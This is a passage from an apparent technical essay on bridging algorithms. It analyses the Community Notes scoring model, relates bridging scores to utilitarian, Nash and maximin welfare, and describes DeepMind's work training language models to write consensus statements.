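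If equal numbers of raters on both sides call the note helpful, *i* + *f* and *i* − *f* must both be close to 1, so *f* must be close to 0 and *i* close to 1. With 20 ratings, the intercept *i* is 20/20.15, or about 0.99, so it accounts for nearly all of the approval.

If the plus side approves a note and the minus side rejects it, then *i* + *f* = 1 and *i* − *f* = 0, so *i* and *f* are both one half. An intercept of one half seems high for a note that half of its raters reject, and it results from setting μ to zero. In the real model, μ and the rater intercepts absorb the ordinary level of approval, so a note gets a positive intercept only if its approval exceeds that level. The table repeats the three cases with 20 ratings each, for μ = 0 and for an assumed μ of 0.5.

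| Ratings | *i* and *f* if μ = 0 | *i* and *f* if μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 helpful, all from the plus side | 0.17 and 0.83 | 0.08 and 0.42 |
| 10 helpful from each side | 0.99 and 0.00 | 0.50 and 0.00 |
| 10 helpful from the plus side, 10 not helpful from the minus side | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.00 and 0.50 |

When μ is 0.5, only the note that both sides approve has an intercept above 0.40, the pilot's threshold for showing a note. When the two sides rate in equal numbers, the intercept is close to the plain average of their approval rates, minus μ. This matters for interpreting the intercept as a welfare function.

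The discount also depends on how far the approving raters are from the middle. If they all have a factor of *a* instead of 1, the intercept's share of one-sided approval becomes λ_f / (λ_f + *a*² × λᵢ). This is 44 per cent at *a* = 0.5 and 100 per cent at *a* = 0. Wojcik and colleagues write that a note needs helpful ratings from raters with diverse factors to get a high intercept. By this formula, a note liked only by people near the middle could also get a high intercept, because the basic model does not discount approval from raters without a detectable viewpoint.

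### From the intercept to a published note

In the pilot, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 received the status "currently rated helpful" and appeared under its post. A note with an intercept of −0.08 or less became "currently rated not helpful", and notes in between stayed at "needs more ratings". Most notes were highly polarised, but those with the highest and lowest intercepts tended to have factors near zero.

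Wojcik and colleagues ran the model twice. The first run gave every note a provisional status, which they used to check the raters. They counted only a note's first five ratings, and only those made within 48 hours of its creation, so that raters could not raise their scores by copying a published result. To be kept, a rater had to match the eventual helpful or not-helpful status at least 66 per cent of the time. Raters who also wrote notes needed at least five provisionally helpful notes for each unhelpful one and an average note intercept of at least 0.05. The filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings, and the second run used the remaining ratings to produce the final scores.

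According to the official Community Notes documentation, such filters are meant to limit misuse by people whose contributions a diverse set of raters consistently finds unhelpful. But the filters cannot distinguish a contributor who often disagrees with the consensus for good reasons from a careless one. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Alimohammadi and colleagues (2026), who argue that moderation by consensus pushes minority raters towards the majority view and would prefer to weight raters by demonstrated reliability.

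The system that X runs today has grown well beyond this procedure. As Andreou and Sirivianos describe it, a high intercept is no longer enough, because the note's viewpoint factor must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. A note with strong appeal to one side can therefore fail even if its intercept is high. Notes also need a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. Documentation from Community Notes (2025) describes several versions of the model, which use the same equation and parameters on different parts of the data:

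- The Core model uses ratings from countries where the programme is well established, such as the United States, on notes that received most of their ratings there.
- The Expansion model extends the scoring to places where the programme started more recently.
- Topic models each use only the notes and ratings on one subject. The software first labels posts that contain certain keywords, then trains a classifier on them to find other posts on the same subject. These models skip the rater filter, because it would leave them with too few ratings.

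Further rules address particular kinds of failure. Raters can tag a note as "incorrect", and a note needs a higher score if that tag is unusually common among raters who the model predicts are unlikely to use it. A separate but similar factorisation handles notes that raters tag as harassment or abuse. A logistic regression predicts whether a note that qualifies as helpful will soon lose that status. According to Community Notes, a note predicted to lose it can wait up to 180 minutes for more ratings, compared with a minimum of 30 minutes for all notes, but matrix factorisation still determines the final status.

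Some of the additions reintroduce groups of raters. In February 2025 Community Notes began to sort raters by the sign of their factor, but only to identify notes that both sides dislike. A note becomes "not helpful" if it has at least three raters on each side, its average rating is 0.4 or less on both sides, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. The regression that predicts whether a note will lose its status also counts ratings separately for raters with factors above +0.3, below −0.3 and in between. So the published system combines a continuous scale with approval rates for groups, but it defines the groups by position on that scale instead of looking for clusters.

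X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check how closely a simple version of the model matches the platform's decisions. Andreou and Sirivianos did this with an earlier fit to 1.57 million notes. A randomly chosen published note has a higher reconstructed intercept than a randomly chosen note rejected as unhelpful 99.3 per cent of the time. When the comparison is with all unpublished notes, this falls to 88 per cent. The viewpoint factor alone does no better than chance, as one would expect if publication does not favour either side. The basic equation still seems to account for most of the separation between good and bad notes, while the added rules matter more for notes in the middle.

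Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, studied 437,396 notes from November 2022 to mid-2024 and found that X had displayed only 10 per cent of them. The model keeps scoring notes as new ratings come in, and 30.2 per cent of the displayed notes later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Displaying a note also changed its ratings, with raters whose past ratings resembled its author's giving it more support and raters with opposite records giving it more negative ratings. A note's intercept is therefore an estimate from the people who have rated it so far, and that group can change once the public sees the note.

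### What the model assumes

Community Notes does not sort raters into groups, so its designers do not have to choose demographic categories like Remesh's or a number of clusters like Polis's. Moderates also do not have to be placed in a camp. A rater with a factor of 0.1 counts as slightly to one side, and a small change in that estimate changes the scores slightly instead of moving the rater into another group.

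The model assumes that one line captures the disagreement that matters. It treats two raters at the same point on that line as having the same viewpoint, even if they disagree strongly about something else, such as how far to trust public health agencies. Andreou and Sirivianos found evidence for this second dimension. The designers still choose which divisions count, but they do so through the number of factors, which is less visible than a list of groups.

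The model also assumes that a rating judges the note's helpfulness, influenced by the rater's leniency and viewpoint. But contributors may be reacting to the post, its author or the idea of correcting it. The factors absorb most of these reactions if they follow the main political divide, but reactions shared by both sides end up in the note's intercept, where the model can't distinguish them from quality. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may rate a misleading note as helpful because it fits what they already believe, and that nothing guarantees a minimum standard of accuracy.

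The model can also find cross-party agreement only where it exists. Wojcik and colleagues worried that on the most contentious subjects no good note would win enough support from both sides, and that in an extreme case the system would identify good notes only on trivial topics. They report, however, that in practice they had seen good notes on contentious political and health questions. The ratings alone cannot establish whether notes with high intercepts tend to be informative, so they tested this on people who had not taken part in the ratings.

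### Effects on readers' beliefs

Wojcik and colleagues ran survey experiments on samples of Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors. Some respondents saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with its note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with a summary of the tweet's main claim and with a summary of the note's, and whether the tweet was accurate. A third group saw both the tweet and the note and rated how helpful the note was.

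The December 2021 survey of 7,387 people compared ways of selecting notes. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorisation were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note. Those who saw notes chosen by the old 84 per cent supermajority rule were 22 per cent less likely to agree. The new method's advantage in perceived helpfulness came mostly from Republicans, 47 per cent of whom found its notes at least somewhat helpful, compared with 35 per cent for the supermajority notes. Among Democrats, the figures were 75 and 71 per cent.

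There are three reasons to discount this comparison. Wojcik and colleagues used the same survey to choose among several algorithms, and an algorithm chosen this way usually performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data. The margins of error for Republicans were about 12 percentage points for the new method and 6 for the supermajority method, wide enough for the two ranges to overlap. The tweets also differed. The published regression implies that, without a note, 32 per cent of respondents agreed with the tweets in the new method's set, compared with 23 per cent in the supermajority set, so the new method's notes had more agreement to reduce.

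The April 2022 survey tested the chosen algorithm on new notes with 15,935 respondents. Wojcik and colleagues began with 103 recent notes that had an intercept of at least 0.3, the top 6 per cent at the time, and used 46 of them. Most of the others belonged to deleted tweets or made no sense out of context, but the researchers also removed three for factual errors. The results therefore describe notes that had passed a human check, which notes on the platform do not get, but some of these notes had intercepts between 0.3 and 0.4, too low for public display.

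Respondents who saw a note were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet's claim. This is a relative change, and the absolute numbers are smaller. The unweighted regression results imply the following rates of agreement:

| | Tweet's claim, without note | Tweet's claim, with note | Note's claim, without note | Note's claim, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 33% | 22% | 38% | 72% |
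| Republicans | 27% | 19% | 36% | 54% |
| Independents | 27% | 19% | 35% | 57% |

Notes reduced agreement with the tweet by similar amounts in each group, and Wojcik and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Acceptance of the note's own claim rose considerably more among Democrats. Overall, 64 per cent of respondents called the notes somewhat or extremely helpful, including 78 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans. If bridging means equal approval, these notes fell well short of it, although only about a fifth of all respondents called them unhelpful.

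Seeing a note, however, had no detectable effect on whether people called the tweet at least somewhat accurate. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a specific claim is wrong but still consider the tweet accurate because it expresses a larger truth. They conclude that studies which ask only about accuracy can miss a real change in belief. But respondents may instead have repeated what the note had just told them about the claim, without thinking much differently about the tweet. The survey also measured beliefs only once, shortly after people read the note, so it can't show how long any change lasted.

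### Effects on sharing

A separate experiment measured behaviour during ordinary use of Twitter. Between 27 July and 27 September 2022, the company made 20 per cent of US users eligible to see notes rated helpful and compared them with users who could not see them. About 2.4 million people in the first group paused on at least one tweet with a note. Wojcik and colleagues report results for three two-week periods:

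| | 7–20 August | 21 August–3 September | 4–17 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | −34% | −33% | −28% |
| Retweets | −30% | −29% | −28% |
| Quote tweets | −14% | −27% | −21% |

These figures are again relative to low starting rates. In the middle period, which had the most data, users who could not see notes retweeted 0.42 per cent of the tweets they viewed, compared with 0.30 per cent for users who could. Too few people went on to follow another account to show whether notes made a difference.

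Delays in the company's data caused the researchers to misclassify some users, which probably made the measured effects smaller than the real ones. But the published margins of error may be too narrow, because the calculation treats millions of views as independent even though many involve the same tweets or people. This is unlikely to change the conclusion that notes reduce engagement with the posts they correct, because the reductions in likes and retweets are large and consistent.

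The experiment gives less support to the bridging method itself. Matrix factorisation had selected every note that participants saw, and notes chosen by a simple majority or by professional fact-checkers might have reduced sharing just as much. Only the December 2021 survey directly compared matrix factorisation with the supermajority rule.

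## How bridging scores relate to utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare

If we treat each group's approval rate as its utility, max-min agreement is maximin welfare across groups, and the Polis product is Nash welfare with equal weight on every group. Within each group, both scores are utilitarian because an approval rate averages 1 for each member who approves and 0 for each who doesn't, so one member's approval can offset another's rejection.

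Polis smooths the rates, so its score matches Nash welfare only approximately. A group whose 8 voters all disagree with a comment gets a rate of 1/10, and a group whose 98 voters all disagree gets 1/100. If a group with many voters unanimously rejects a comment, the Polis score therefore falls close to zero but never reaches it.

### One family of rules

Blair and colleagues propose a family of scores, the *p*-means, that contains all three welfare functions. Let a_A and a_B be the approval rates in groups A and B, and *w* the share of people who belong to A. The letter *p* now stands for a number that the designer chooses:

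M_p = (*w* × a_A^p + (1 − *w*) × a_B^p)^(1/p)

- At *p* = 1, this is utilitarian welfare, the average weighted by group size.
- At *p* = 0, the formula would divide by zero, but its limit is a_A^w × a_B^(1 − w), a Nash welfare in which larger groups have larger exponents.
- As *p* falls towards −∞, the result approaches the minimum, or maximin.

Large negative exponents have this effect because they make the smaller rate's term much larger than the other. With rates of 0.70 and 0.55 and *p* = −10, the two powers are about 35 and 395, so the sum depends mostly on the lower rate. Blair and colleagues exclude values of *p* above 1, which would reward uneven approval.

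They derive the family from three axioms:

- Additivity: the score comes from transforming each group's rate with the same continuous function, averaging the results by group size, and transforming that average.
- Linearity: multiplying both rates by the same number multiplies the score by that number.
- Weak proportionality: for a given overall approval rate, no division of the approvers scores higher than equal rates in both groups.

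The *p*-means are the only scores that satisfy all three conditions, up to multiplication by a constant. Linearity excludes the most alternatives, because it restricts the transformation to powers and logarithms. Weak proportionality then rules out *p* above 1 but allows *p* = 1, where every way of dividing the same number of approvers between the groups gets the same score.

The result extends earlier work on any number of groups. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, starts from the standard axioms of welfare economics and adds two of his own, which fix the units and scale of the result. He too arrives at the weighted *p*-means, which he calls power means, and *Optimal Voting* (2026) credits him with first proposing them as welfare functions in voting. One of the standard axioms, the Pigou-Dalton principle, holds that welfare never falls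 when utilities move closer to their average and the average stays the same. Another, independence of unconcerned agents, holds that if a group is indifferent between two options, its level of utility should not affect how they are ranked. For example, if a third group approves two texts at the same rate, their ranking should be the same whether that rate is 0.2 or 0.9.

The minimum is only a limit of the family and breaks some of these axioms. If the third group's rate of 0.2 is the lowest for both texts, the texts tie, however much the other groups prefer one of them. *Optimal Voting* cites a related finding that no sum of one term per voter can exactly equal egalitarian welfare, another name for maximin.

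Other researchers write the same family in terms of inequality aversion, α = 1 − *p*, where α = 0 is utilitarian, α = 1 is Nash and α = ∞ is maximin. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) applies this form to individual people instead of groups. Changing α made no reliable difference to the agreement measured in that study.

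The parameter α has a direct interpretation. At the margin, an extra approver in group B raises the score (a_A / a_B)^α times as much as an extra approver in group A. For an answer with rates of 0.95 and 0.10, the multiple is 1 at α = 0, 9.5 at α = 1 and about 90 at α = 2. (These multiples also affect how hard a model trained on the score is pushed to please each group.)

### Scoring the four answers

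In the invented example about charging drivers to enter a city centre, group A has 70 per cent of the raters and group B has 30 per cent. The four rules give these scores:

| Answer | Approval in A and B | Weighted average | Population-weighted Nash | Equal-weight product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.95 and 0.10 | 0.695 | 0.484 | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Compromise | 0.70 and 0.55 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.385 | 0.55 |
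| Vague | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.60 |
| Minority-favoured | 0.45 and 0.95 | 0.600 | 0.563 | 0.4275 | 0.45 |

Each rule puts a different answer first.

The one-sided answer has the highest weighted average because group A is large. Its approval is 25 percentage points higher than the compromise's in A, which adds 17.5 points to the average, and 45 points lower in B, which subtracts only 13.5. The vague answer has the highest minimum because every other answer falls below 60 per cent in one of the groups.

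The two versions of Nash welfare both depend on proportional changes, but they rank the compromise and the minority-favoured answer in opposite orders. Moving from the compromise to the minority-favoured answer multiplies A's rate by 0.64 and B's by 1.73. With equal weights, the product of these factors is 1.11, so the score rises. With population weights, the factors become 0.64^0.7 = 0.73 and 1.73^0.3 = 1.18. Their product is about 0.86, so the score falls and the compromise ranks first.

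The minority-favoured answer wins more because the two groups have equal weights than because their approval rates are multiplied. The plain average of its two rates, 0.70, is also the highest of the four. With population weights, it cannot win for any *p* up to 1. Cousins proves that a *p*-mean rises with *p* unless all the utilities are equal, so in that range this answer never scores more than its overall approval of 0.60, and the vague answer scores 0.60 at every *p*.

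The compromise has the highest population-weighted score for *p* from about −12.6 to about 0.75, or α from 13.6 down to 0.25. The one-sided answer scores highest above that range of *p*, and the vague one scores highest below it. In this example, then, a designer who wants some protection for the smaller group doesn't need to choose *p* precisely, but using the minimum would select the vague answer instead of the compromise.

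Subtracting a penalty for inequality is a simpler approach, but it can lower an answer's score when one group's approval rises, which no *p*-mean does. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) defines a "risk-adjusted" welfare, the average utility minus a chosen multiple of its standard deviation. With a multiple of 1, the vague answer scores 0.600 for these two groups, the compromise 0.586, the minority-favoured answer 0.371 and the one-sided answer 0.305. If B's approval of the minority-favoured answer rises from 0.95 to 1 while A's stays the same, the gap between the groups widens and the answer's score falls from 0.371 to 0.363.

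### Splitting a group in two

If an analyst divides group B into two groups, each with 15 per cent of the raters and the same approval rates as before, the weighted average, the population-weighted Nash score and the minimum all stay the same. One reason Cousins gives for using population weights is that dividing a group into parts with equal utility should not change total welfare.

The equal-weight product does change, because B's rate now enters twice:

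| Answer | Original groups | B split in two | A split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Compromise | 0.385 | 0.212 | 0.270 |
| Vague | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| Minority-favoured | 0.4275 | 0.406 | 0.192 |

Splitting B moves the vague answer ahead of the compromise. Splitting A puts the compromise first and moves the minority-favoured answer from first place to third. Taking the cube root of the product of the three rates, which gives their geometric mean, would not change these rankings.

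Real clusters are never identical, but assuming they are isolates one effect of splitting a cluster. This effect matters for Polis, where the number of clusters can vary. If the software finds two clusters among the charge's supporters and one among its opponents, the supporters' views count twice.

Population weights would remove this problem, but they give small groups less influence, and protecting small groups may be the reason for using a bridging score. Equal weights are easier to defend when the groups are parties to a conflict, as in the dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, because the conflict defines the groups rather than a clustering method. Where an algorithm draws the groups, population weights seem the safer default. The minimum suits lists of overlapping groups, such as Remesh's. Each person belongs to several of those groups, so the groups' shares of the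 population add up to more than 1, but listing a group twice doesn't change the minimum.

### The note intercept as a weighted average

A simplified version of the Community Notes model shows which welfare function the note intercept resembles. Suppose every rater in group A has the same fixed viewpoint factor f_A, and every rater in group B has the same fixed factor f_B. Every rating is 1 or 0, μ and the rater intercepts are zero, and there are no penalties. The model fits one note's intercept *i* and factor *f*.

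The prediction for every rater in A is *i* + *f* × f_A. The squared error is smallest when this equals the average rating in A, which is the approval rate a_A. The same holds for B, so

*i* + *f* × f_A = a_A

*i* + *f* × f_B = a_B

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the note's factor, *f* = (a_A − a_B) / (f_A − f_B). Putting this back into either equation gives the intercept:

*i* = (f_A × a_B − f_B × a_A) / (f_A − f_B)

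This is a weighted average of the two approval rates. The weight on a_A is −f_B / (f_A − f_B), the weight on a_B is f_A / (f_A − f_B), and they add up to 1. If zero lies between the groups, both weights are positive and each is proportional to the other group's distance from zero, so the group closer to zero counts for more. The number of ratings from each group doesn't appear in the formula.

If the groups are at +1 and −1, each has a weight of one half, and the intercept is the plain average of their approval rates. If zero is the population's average position, then *w* × f_A + (1 − *w*) × f_B = 0, the weights become *w* and 1 − *w*, and the intercept is the overall approval rate. For groups of 70 and 30 per cent, factors of 0.6 and −1.4 meet this condition.

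Where zero falls on the factor scale can decide which answer wins. With factors of +1 and −1, the intercepts are 0.525 for the one-sided answer, 0.625 for the compromise, 0.600 for the vague answer and 0.700 for the minority-favoured answer, which ranks first. With factors of 0.6 and −1.4, the intercepts equal the weighted averages in the table of scores, and the one-sided answer ranks first. A nonzero μ would lower all the intercepts equally.

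The intercept is additive, so a gain in one group offsets a loss in the other at a constant rate, however low the other group's approval already is. If everyone in A approves a note and everyone in B rejects it, the plain average is 0.5, while Nash welfare and maximin are both zero. In this simplified model, the intercept is closer to a utilitarian score than to Nash welfare or maximin, even though the system is known for requiring agreement between viewpoints.

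Much of the strictness comes from the high threshold for publication. If the factors are again +1 and −1 and μ is 0.5, an intercept of 0.40 requires an average approval rate of 0.90. Neither group's rate can exceed 1, so neither can be below 0.80. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the smaller group's rate could be as low as 0.67. A high enough threshold on the average therefore guarantees a minimum approval rate in each group. A developer who used the intercept to choose the best of several answers, without any threshold, would lose this guarantee.

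### What the penalties and the factor limit change

Without penalties, the ratings cannot determine where zero lies, because adding a constant *c* to every rater's factor and subtracting *c* × *f* from every note's intercept leaves every prediction unchanged. The penalties determine the zero point. The penalty on rater factors is smallest when the raters' average factor is zero, which pushes the groups' weights towards their shares of the raters. But the penalty on note intercepts can move zero away from that average. Each group's weight in the final score is thus partly a by-product of terms that Wojcik and colleagues introduced to make the model cautious.

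Penalties matter more when nearly all the ratings come from one side. With the pilot's penalties of 0.15 and 0.03, fixed factors of +1 and −1, μ at zero and 20 ratings in total, the intercept is:

| Ratings from A and B | Intercept |
|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.50 × a_A + 0.50 × a_B |
| 19 and 1 | 0.48 × a_A + 0.48 × a_B |
| 20 and 0 | 0.17 × a_A |

A single rater from B has nearly as much influence as 19 from A combined. Without that rater, the same support from A adds about a third as much to the intercept. In all three rows, the intercept is a weighted sum of the ratings, so the penalties change the weights but not the additive form. In the full model, the software also re-estimates the raters' factors from the ratings, so the intercept is no longer exactly linear in the ratings.

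The current system requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. By the formula above, this limits the gap between the two approval rates to half the distance between the groups. With raters at +1 and −1, the limit excludes nothing, since the gap cannot exceed 1. With raters at +0.7 and −0.7, the largest permitted gap is 0.7, and only the one-sided answer of the four exceeds it.

Under this limit, a note can stop qualifying because one group's approval rises. With raters at +0.7 and −0.7, a note with approval rates of 0.80 and 0.15 passes, but one with rates of 0.95 and 0.15 fails. Cousins's axioms require welfare to rise when one group's utility rises and no other group's falls. The intercept satisfies this requirement as long as zero lies between the groups. The combined rule doesn't, because it is an average with a separate cap on how unequal the groups' approval may be.

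### Approval as a measure of utility

The welfare formulas apply to any list of positive numbers. *Welfarist Formulations for Diverse Similarity Search* (2026) applies Nash welfare to image search, with attributes such as colours in the place of people. A search for "shirts" then returns several colours, while a search for "blue shirt" still returns blue ones. Colours cannot be better or worse off, so a high score does not by itself show that anyone benefits. For bridging scores, that depends on whether approval rates are reasonable measures of utility.

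Approval rates don't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose that everyone who approves the vague answer finds it unobjectionable, while everyone who approves one of the others thinks it very good. If mild approval is worth half as much as strong approval, the vague answer's utilities are 0.30 in both groups. The compromise, with 0.70 and 0.55, then beats it in both groups and has the highest minimum of the four. The vague answer led under maximin because all approval was counted equally.

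Finer ratings would help, but they may be hard to compare, because some people or groups may give high ratings more readily than others. Bakker and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement on a seven-point scale. To combine individual preferences, they assumed for simplicity that preferences are cardinal and comparable, meaning that the ratings measure how much people like a text and that a given rating reflects the same degree of liking for everyone.

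Nash welfare has the advantage that its ranking stays the same if one group approves every answer proportionally less often. Suppose group B's members become stricter and their approval rates halve. All the Nash products also halve, so their order is unchanged. Under maximin, however, the winner changes. B's rates for the four answers become 0.05, 0.275, 0.30 and 0.475, and the minority-favoured answer replaces the vague one as the answer with the highest minimum, at 0.45.

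But Nash welfare depends on where zero is set. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* defines it as the average logarithm of utility and notes that utilities must therefore be strictly positive. With approval rates, zero means that nobody in the group approves. Treating this as zero utility is a convention, since a group might prefer an answer it rejects to no answer at all.

Suppose approval is worth 3 and rejection 2, instead of 1 and 0. This adds 2 to every group's average utility, so the weighted averages and the minimums rank the answers as before. The one-sided answer now gives the groups average utilities of 2.95 and 2.10, and the compromise gives them 2.70 and 2.55. Their population-weighted Nash scores are 2.66 and 2.65, so the one-sided answer now ranks slightly above the compromise. Group B's low approval no longer brings its utility close to zero, so it lowers the Nash score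 less.

Counting rejections instead of approvals can also change which text ranks higher. Cousins calls a measure of overall harm "malfare" and shows that minimising it is not generally the same as maximising welfare, except in the utilitarian and maximin cases. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. One text has approval rates of 0.85 and 0.10, and another has 0.30 in both groups. The second text has the higher Nash product, 0.090 against 0.085. One of Cousins's malfare measures is the square root of the average squared rejection rate. It is 0.65 for the first text and 0.70 for the second, so by this measure the first does less harm. Cousins prefers malfare for many machine-learning tasks, partly because estimates of the geometric mean can be statistically unstable. When a group's approval rate is near zero, one more approval in a small sample can double the product.

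### Unhappy individuals and varied approvers

An answer can have equal approval rates in both groups and still leave many people dissatisfied. For example, 40 per cent of each group reject the vague answer. Max-min agreement protects the group with the lowest average, which is a much weaker commitment than protecting the worst-off person.

Applying the *p*-means directly to individuals would not help if the only data are approvals and rejections. If a share *s* of people approve a text, and approval is worth 1 and rejection 0, the *p*-mean is *s*^(1/p) when *p* is above 0 and at most 1, which always ranks texts by total approval. When *p* is 0 or below, every text that anyone rejects scores zero. The *p*-means therefore offer useful options between total approval and a veto for everyone only after people are averaged into groups. They then register only inequality between those groups.

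Blair and colleagues average scores over many splits, which weakens the link to maximin. For a single split, they interpret the *p*-mean as the welfare of two groups. The final score averages these values, so good results on some splits can compensate for a terrible result on another. For example, a comment with a minimum of 0.9 on nine splits and 0 on the tenth averages 0.81. It scores higher than a comment with a minimum of 0.80 on all ten, even though one side of a dispute completely rejects the first comment.

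Pairwise disagreement departs further from welfare because it depends partly on how a comment's approvers voted on other comments. The score can therefore change even if everyone's opinion of this comment stays the same. Suppose everyone approves a comment and votes identically on everything else. Every *p*-mean gives the comment the highest score, 1, but pairwise disagreement gives it zero because there are no divisions to bridge. This is reasonable for a measure of bridging, but variety of opinion among a comment's approvers isn't a benefit to any group.

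Some measures of agreement between groups also reward shared rejection. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* considers the formula a_A × a_B + (1 − a_A) × (1 − a_B), which is high whenever the two groups respond in the same way. A statement that everyone rejects therefore scores 1, the same as one that everyone approves. The paper uses the minimum of a_A and a_B instead because it more clearly reflects shared endorsement.

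### When the rules agree

If each text's approval rate is the same in both groups, every *p*-mean equals that rate and the product equals its square, so all these rules rank the texts the same way. They also agree when one text has a higher approval rate than another in both groups. The simplified note intercept ranks such a pair the same way if zero lies between the groups.

The population-weighted *p*-means can agree on which of two texts is better even when each group prefers a different one. With two groups, this happens for every *p* up to 1 if the same group has the lower approval rate for both texts, and one text has both the higher minimum and the higher weighted average. Moving from the losing text to the winning one then amounts to shifting approval from the group with more to the group with less, possibly with some extra approval added. Every *p*-mean in this range scores the winning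 text at least as high as the losing one after such a shift.

One text can beat another on both average and minimum approval but lose on Nash welfare, which lies between the two, if the less approving group is different for each text. Suppose two groups make up 70 and 30 per cent of the population. Their approval rates are 0.45 and 1.00 for text A, and 0.70 and 0.40 for text B. Text A wins on the weighted average, by 0.615 to 0.610, and on the minimum, by 0.45 to 0.40, but text B wins on population-weighted Nash welfare, by 0.59 to 0.57.

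With better candidates, all the rules can select the same answer. Suppose the assistant in the example writes a fifth answer, which 80 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B approve. Group A still approves the one-sided answer more often, and group B still approves the minority-favoured answer more often. But the new answer's minimum, 0.70, is higher than the weighted average of any other answer, so it wins under every population-weighted *p*-mean. It also has the highest equal-weight product, 0.56, and the highest plain average, 0.75.

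## Training language models to write consensus statements

The choice of welfare function matters less when someone writes a better text, as the fifth answer about charging drivers showed. Language models make it easy to produce many texts. Since 2022, researchers have used these models to write consensus statements, which are texts written so that all members of a divided group can endorse them.

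### Predicting each person's agreement

This line of work began with Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind. In their system, four or five people each write a short paragraph on a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" The software then produces a statement for the group in four steps:

1. A language model receives the question and all the opinions, and writes 16 candidate statements.
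2. A reward model receives the question, one member's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that member would agree with the candidate. For a group of five, it makes 80 such predictions.
3. A social welfare function combines the members' predicted scores into one number for each candidate.
4. The group sees the candidate with the highest number.

This reward model receives the rater's own opinion, which a standard one does not, so it can predict that a supporter and an opponent of a road charge will react differently to the same sentence. Its predictions are graded, so candidate statements can be compared by their lowest predicted score across individuals. These minimums would usually be tied if the model predicted only approval or disapproval.

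Bakker and colleagues started with Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote 152 questions and used Chinchilla to generate 3,500 more in the same style. They removed questions that made no sense, needed specialist knowledge or might provoke extremist or discriminatory remarks, which left 2,922. 3,211 people in the UK took part in 746 groups, about half of them during training and the rest in the tests. Each participant rated every statement twice for agreement and twice for quality, on seven-point scales. The researchers discarded the ratings of about a third of participants because their first and second ratings were too inconsistent.

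To improve the writing, Bakker and colleagues trained Chinchilla further on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. They ignored agreement at this stage so that the candidate statements would still express a range of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train the reward model to predict which of two statements a given person had rated higher. After two rounds of collecting ratings and retraining, they had 10,434 such pairs.

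In more than 70 per cent of comparisons, groups preferred the resulting statements to those from Chinchilla given only a prompt. Most of this gain came from the extra training on well-written statements. In a regression on individual ratings, that training raised agreement by 0.40 on a log-odds scale, and selecting the best of 16 candidates added 0.12. On topics absent from the training data, the figures were 0.35 and 0.26.

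In another test, participants rated three of the system's statements and the opinions written by the other three members of their group. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65 per cent of the time, or 59.5 per cent on new topics. But the opinions were a weak standard, because people had written them to explain their own views, not to find agreement.

About half of the questions divided the group that discussed them. In 41 per cent of these cases, at least one of the system's statements won at least mild agreement from every member.

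A system could do well in such tests by writing sensible statements that would please almost any group. To check for this, Bakker and colleagues secretly left out one or two members' opinions when generating some of the statements. On a seven-point scale, the omitted members agreed with these statements 0.47 points less on average than the included members did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73), but rated their quality about the same. The statements therefore depended on what the group had written, although the gap was small enough to suggest that much of their appeal was general.

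### Why changing the welfare function made no difference

The welfare function only affects which candidate the system selects, so Bakker and colleagues could change it without retraining the models. They compared statements selected by the average, the Nash product and the minimum of the predicted scores. If selection worked as intended, statements selected by the average would have the highest average rating from participants, and likewise for the product and the minimum. None of the three had the expected advantage. In the only comparison that differed reliably from chance, statements selected by the average had a higher minimum rating than those selected by the minimum, the opposite of the intended result.

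Bakker and colleagues suggest that the three functions select similar statements because selecting by the average already helps the least satisfied member. Their main results support this explanation, since selecting by the average also raised the lowest rating in the group. The candidates may also have been too similar. All 16 came from one model responding to the same opinions, and if they differed mainly in clarity, the clearest would please everyone most and be selected by every function.

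Errors in the reward model could explain the reversed comparison too. Suppose each prediction has an independent error of about one point. Averaging five predictions partly cancels the errors, leaving a typical error of about 0.45 points (1/√5). The minimum is a single member's predicted score, so its error is usually larger. Selecting the highest minimum among 16 candidates may therefore favour a statement whose strongest critic the model failed to identify.

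A further problem comes from training on pairs. The reward model learned which of two statements a person preferred, but nothing in this training fixed one person's scores relative to another's. The following scores are invented:

| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | 1.25 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 1 |

X has the higher average score, and Y has the higher minimum. If we add 3 to both of member 2's scores, member 2 still prefers Y by the same margin, so the new scores fit the training data equally well. X still has the higher average, 2.75 against 2.5, but it now also has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. Training on these pairs therefore rewards the model for ranking statements correctly by average, but not for correctly identifying who is worst off. Its scores may still have been roughly comparable between people, but the training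 did not ensure this.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants to rate all 16 candidates and applying the three functions to the real ratings. If the functions still selected the same statement, the candidates would be too similar for the choice of function to matter. If they selected different ones, the reward model would be the more likely cause of the null result. Without such a test, that result is weak evidence about welfare functions in general.

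### The Habermas Machine

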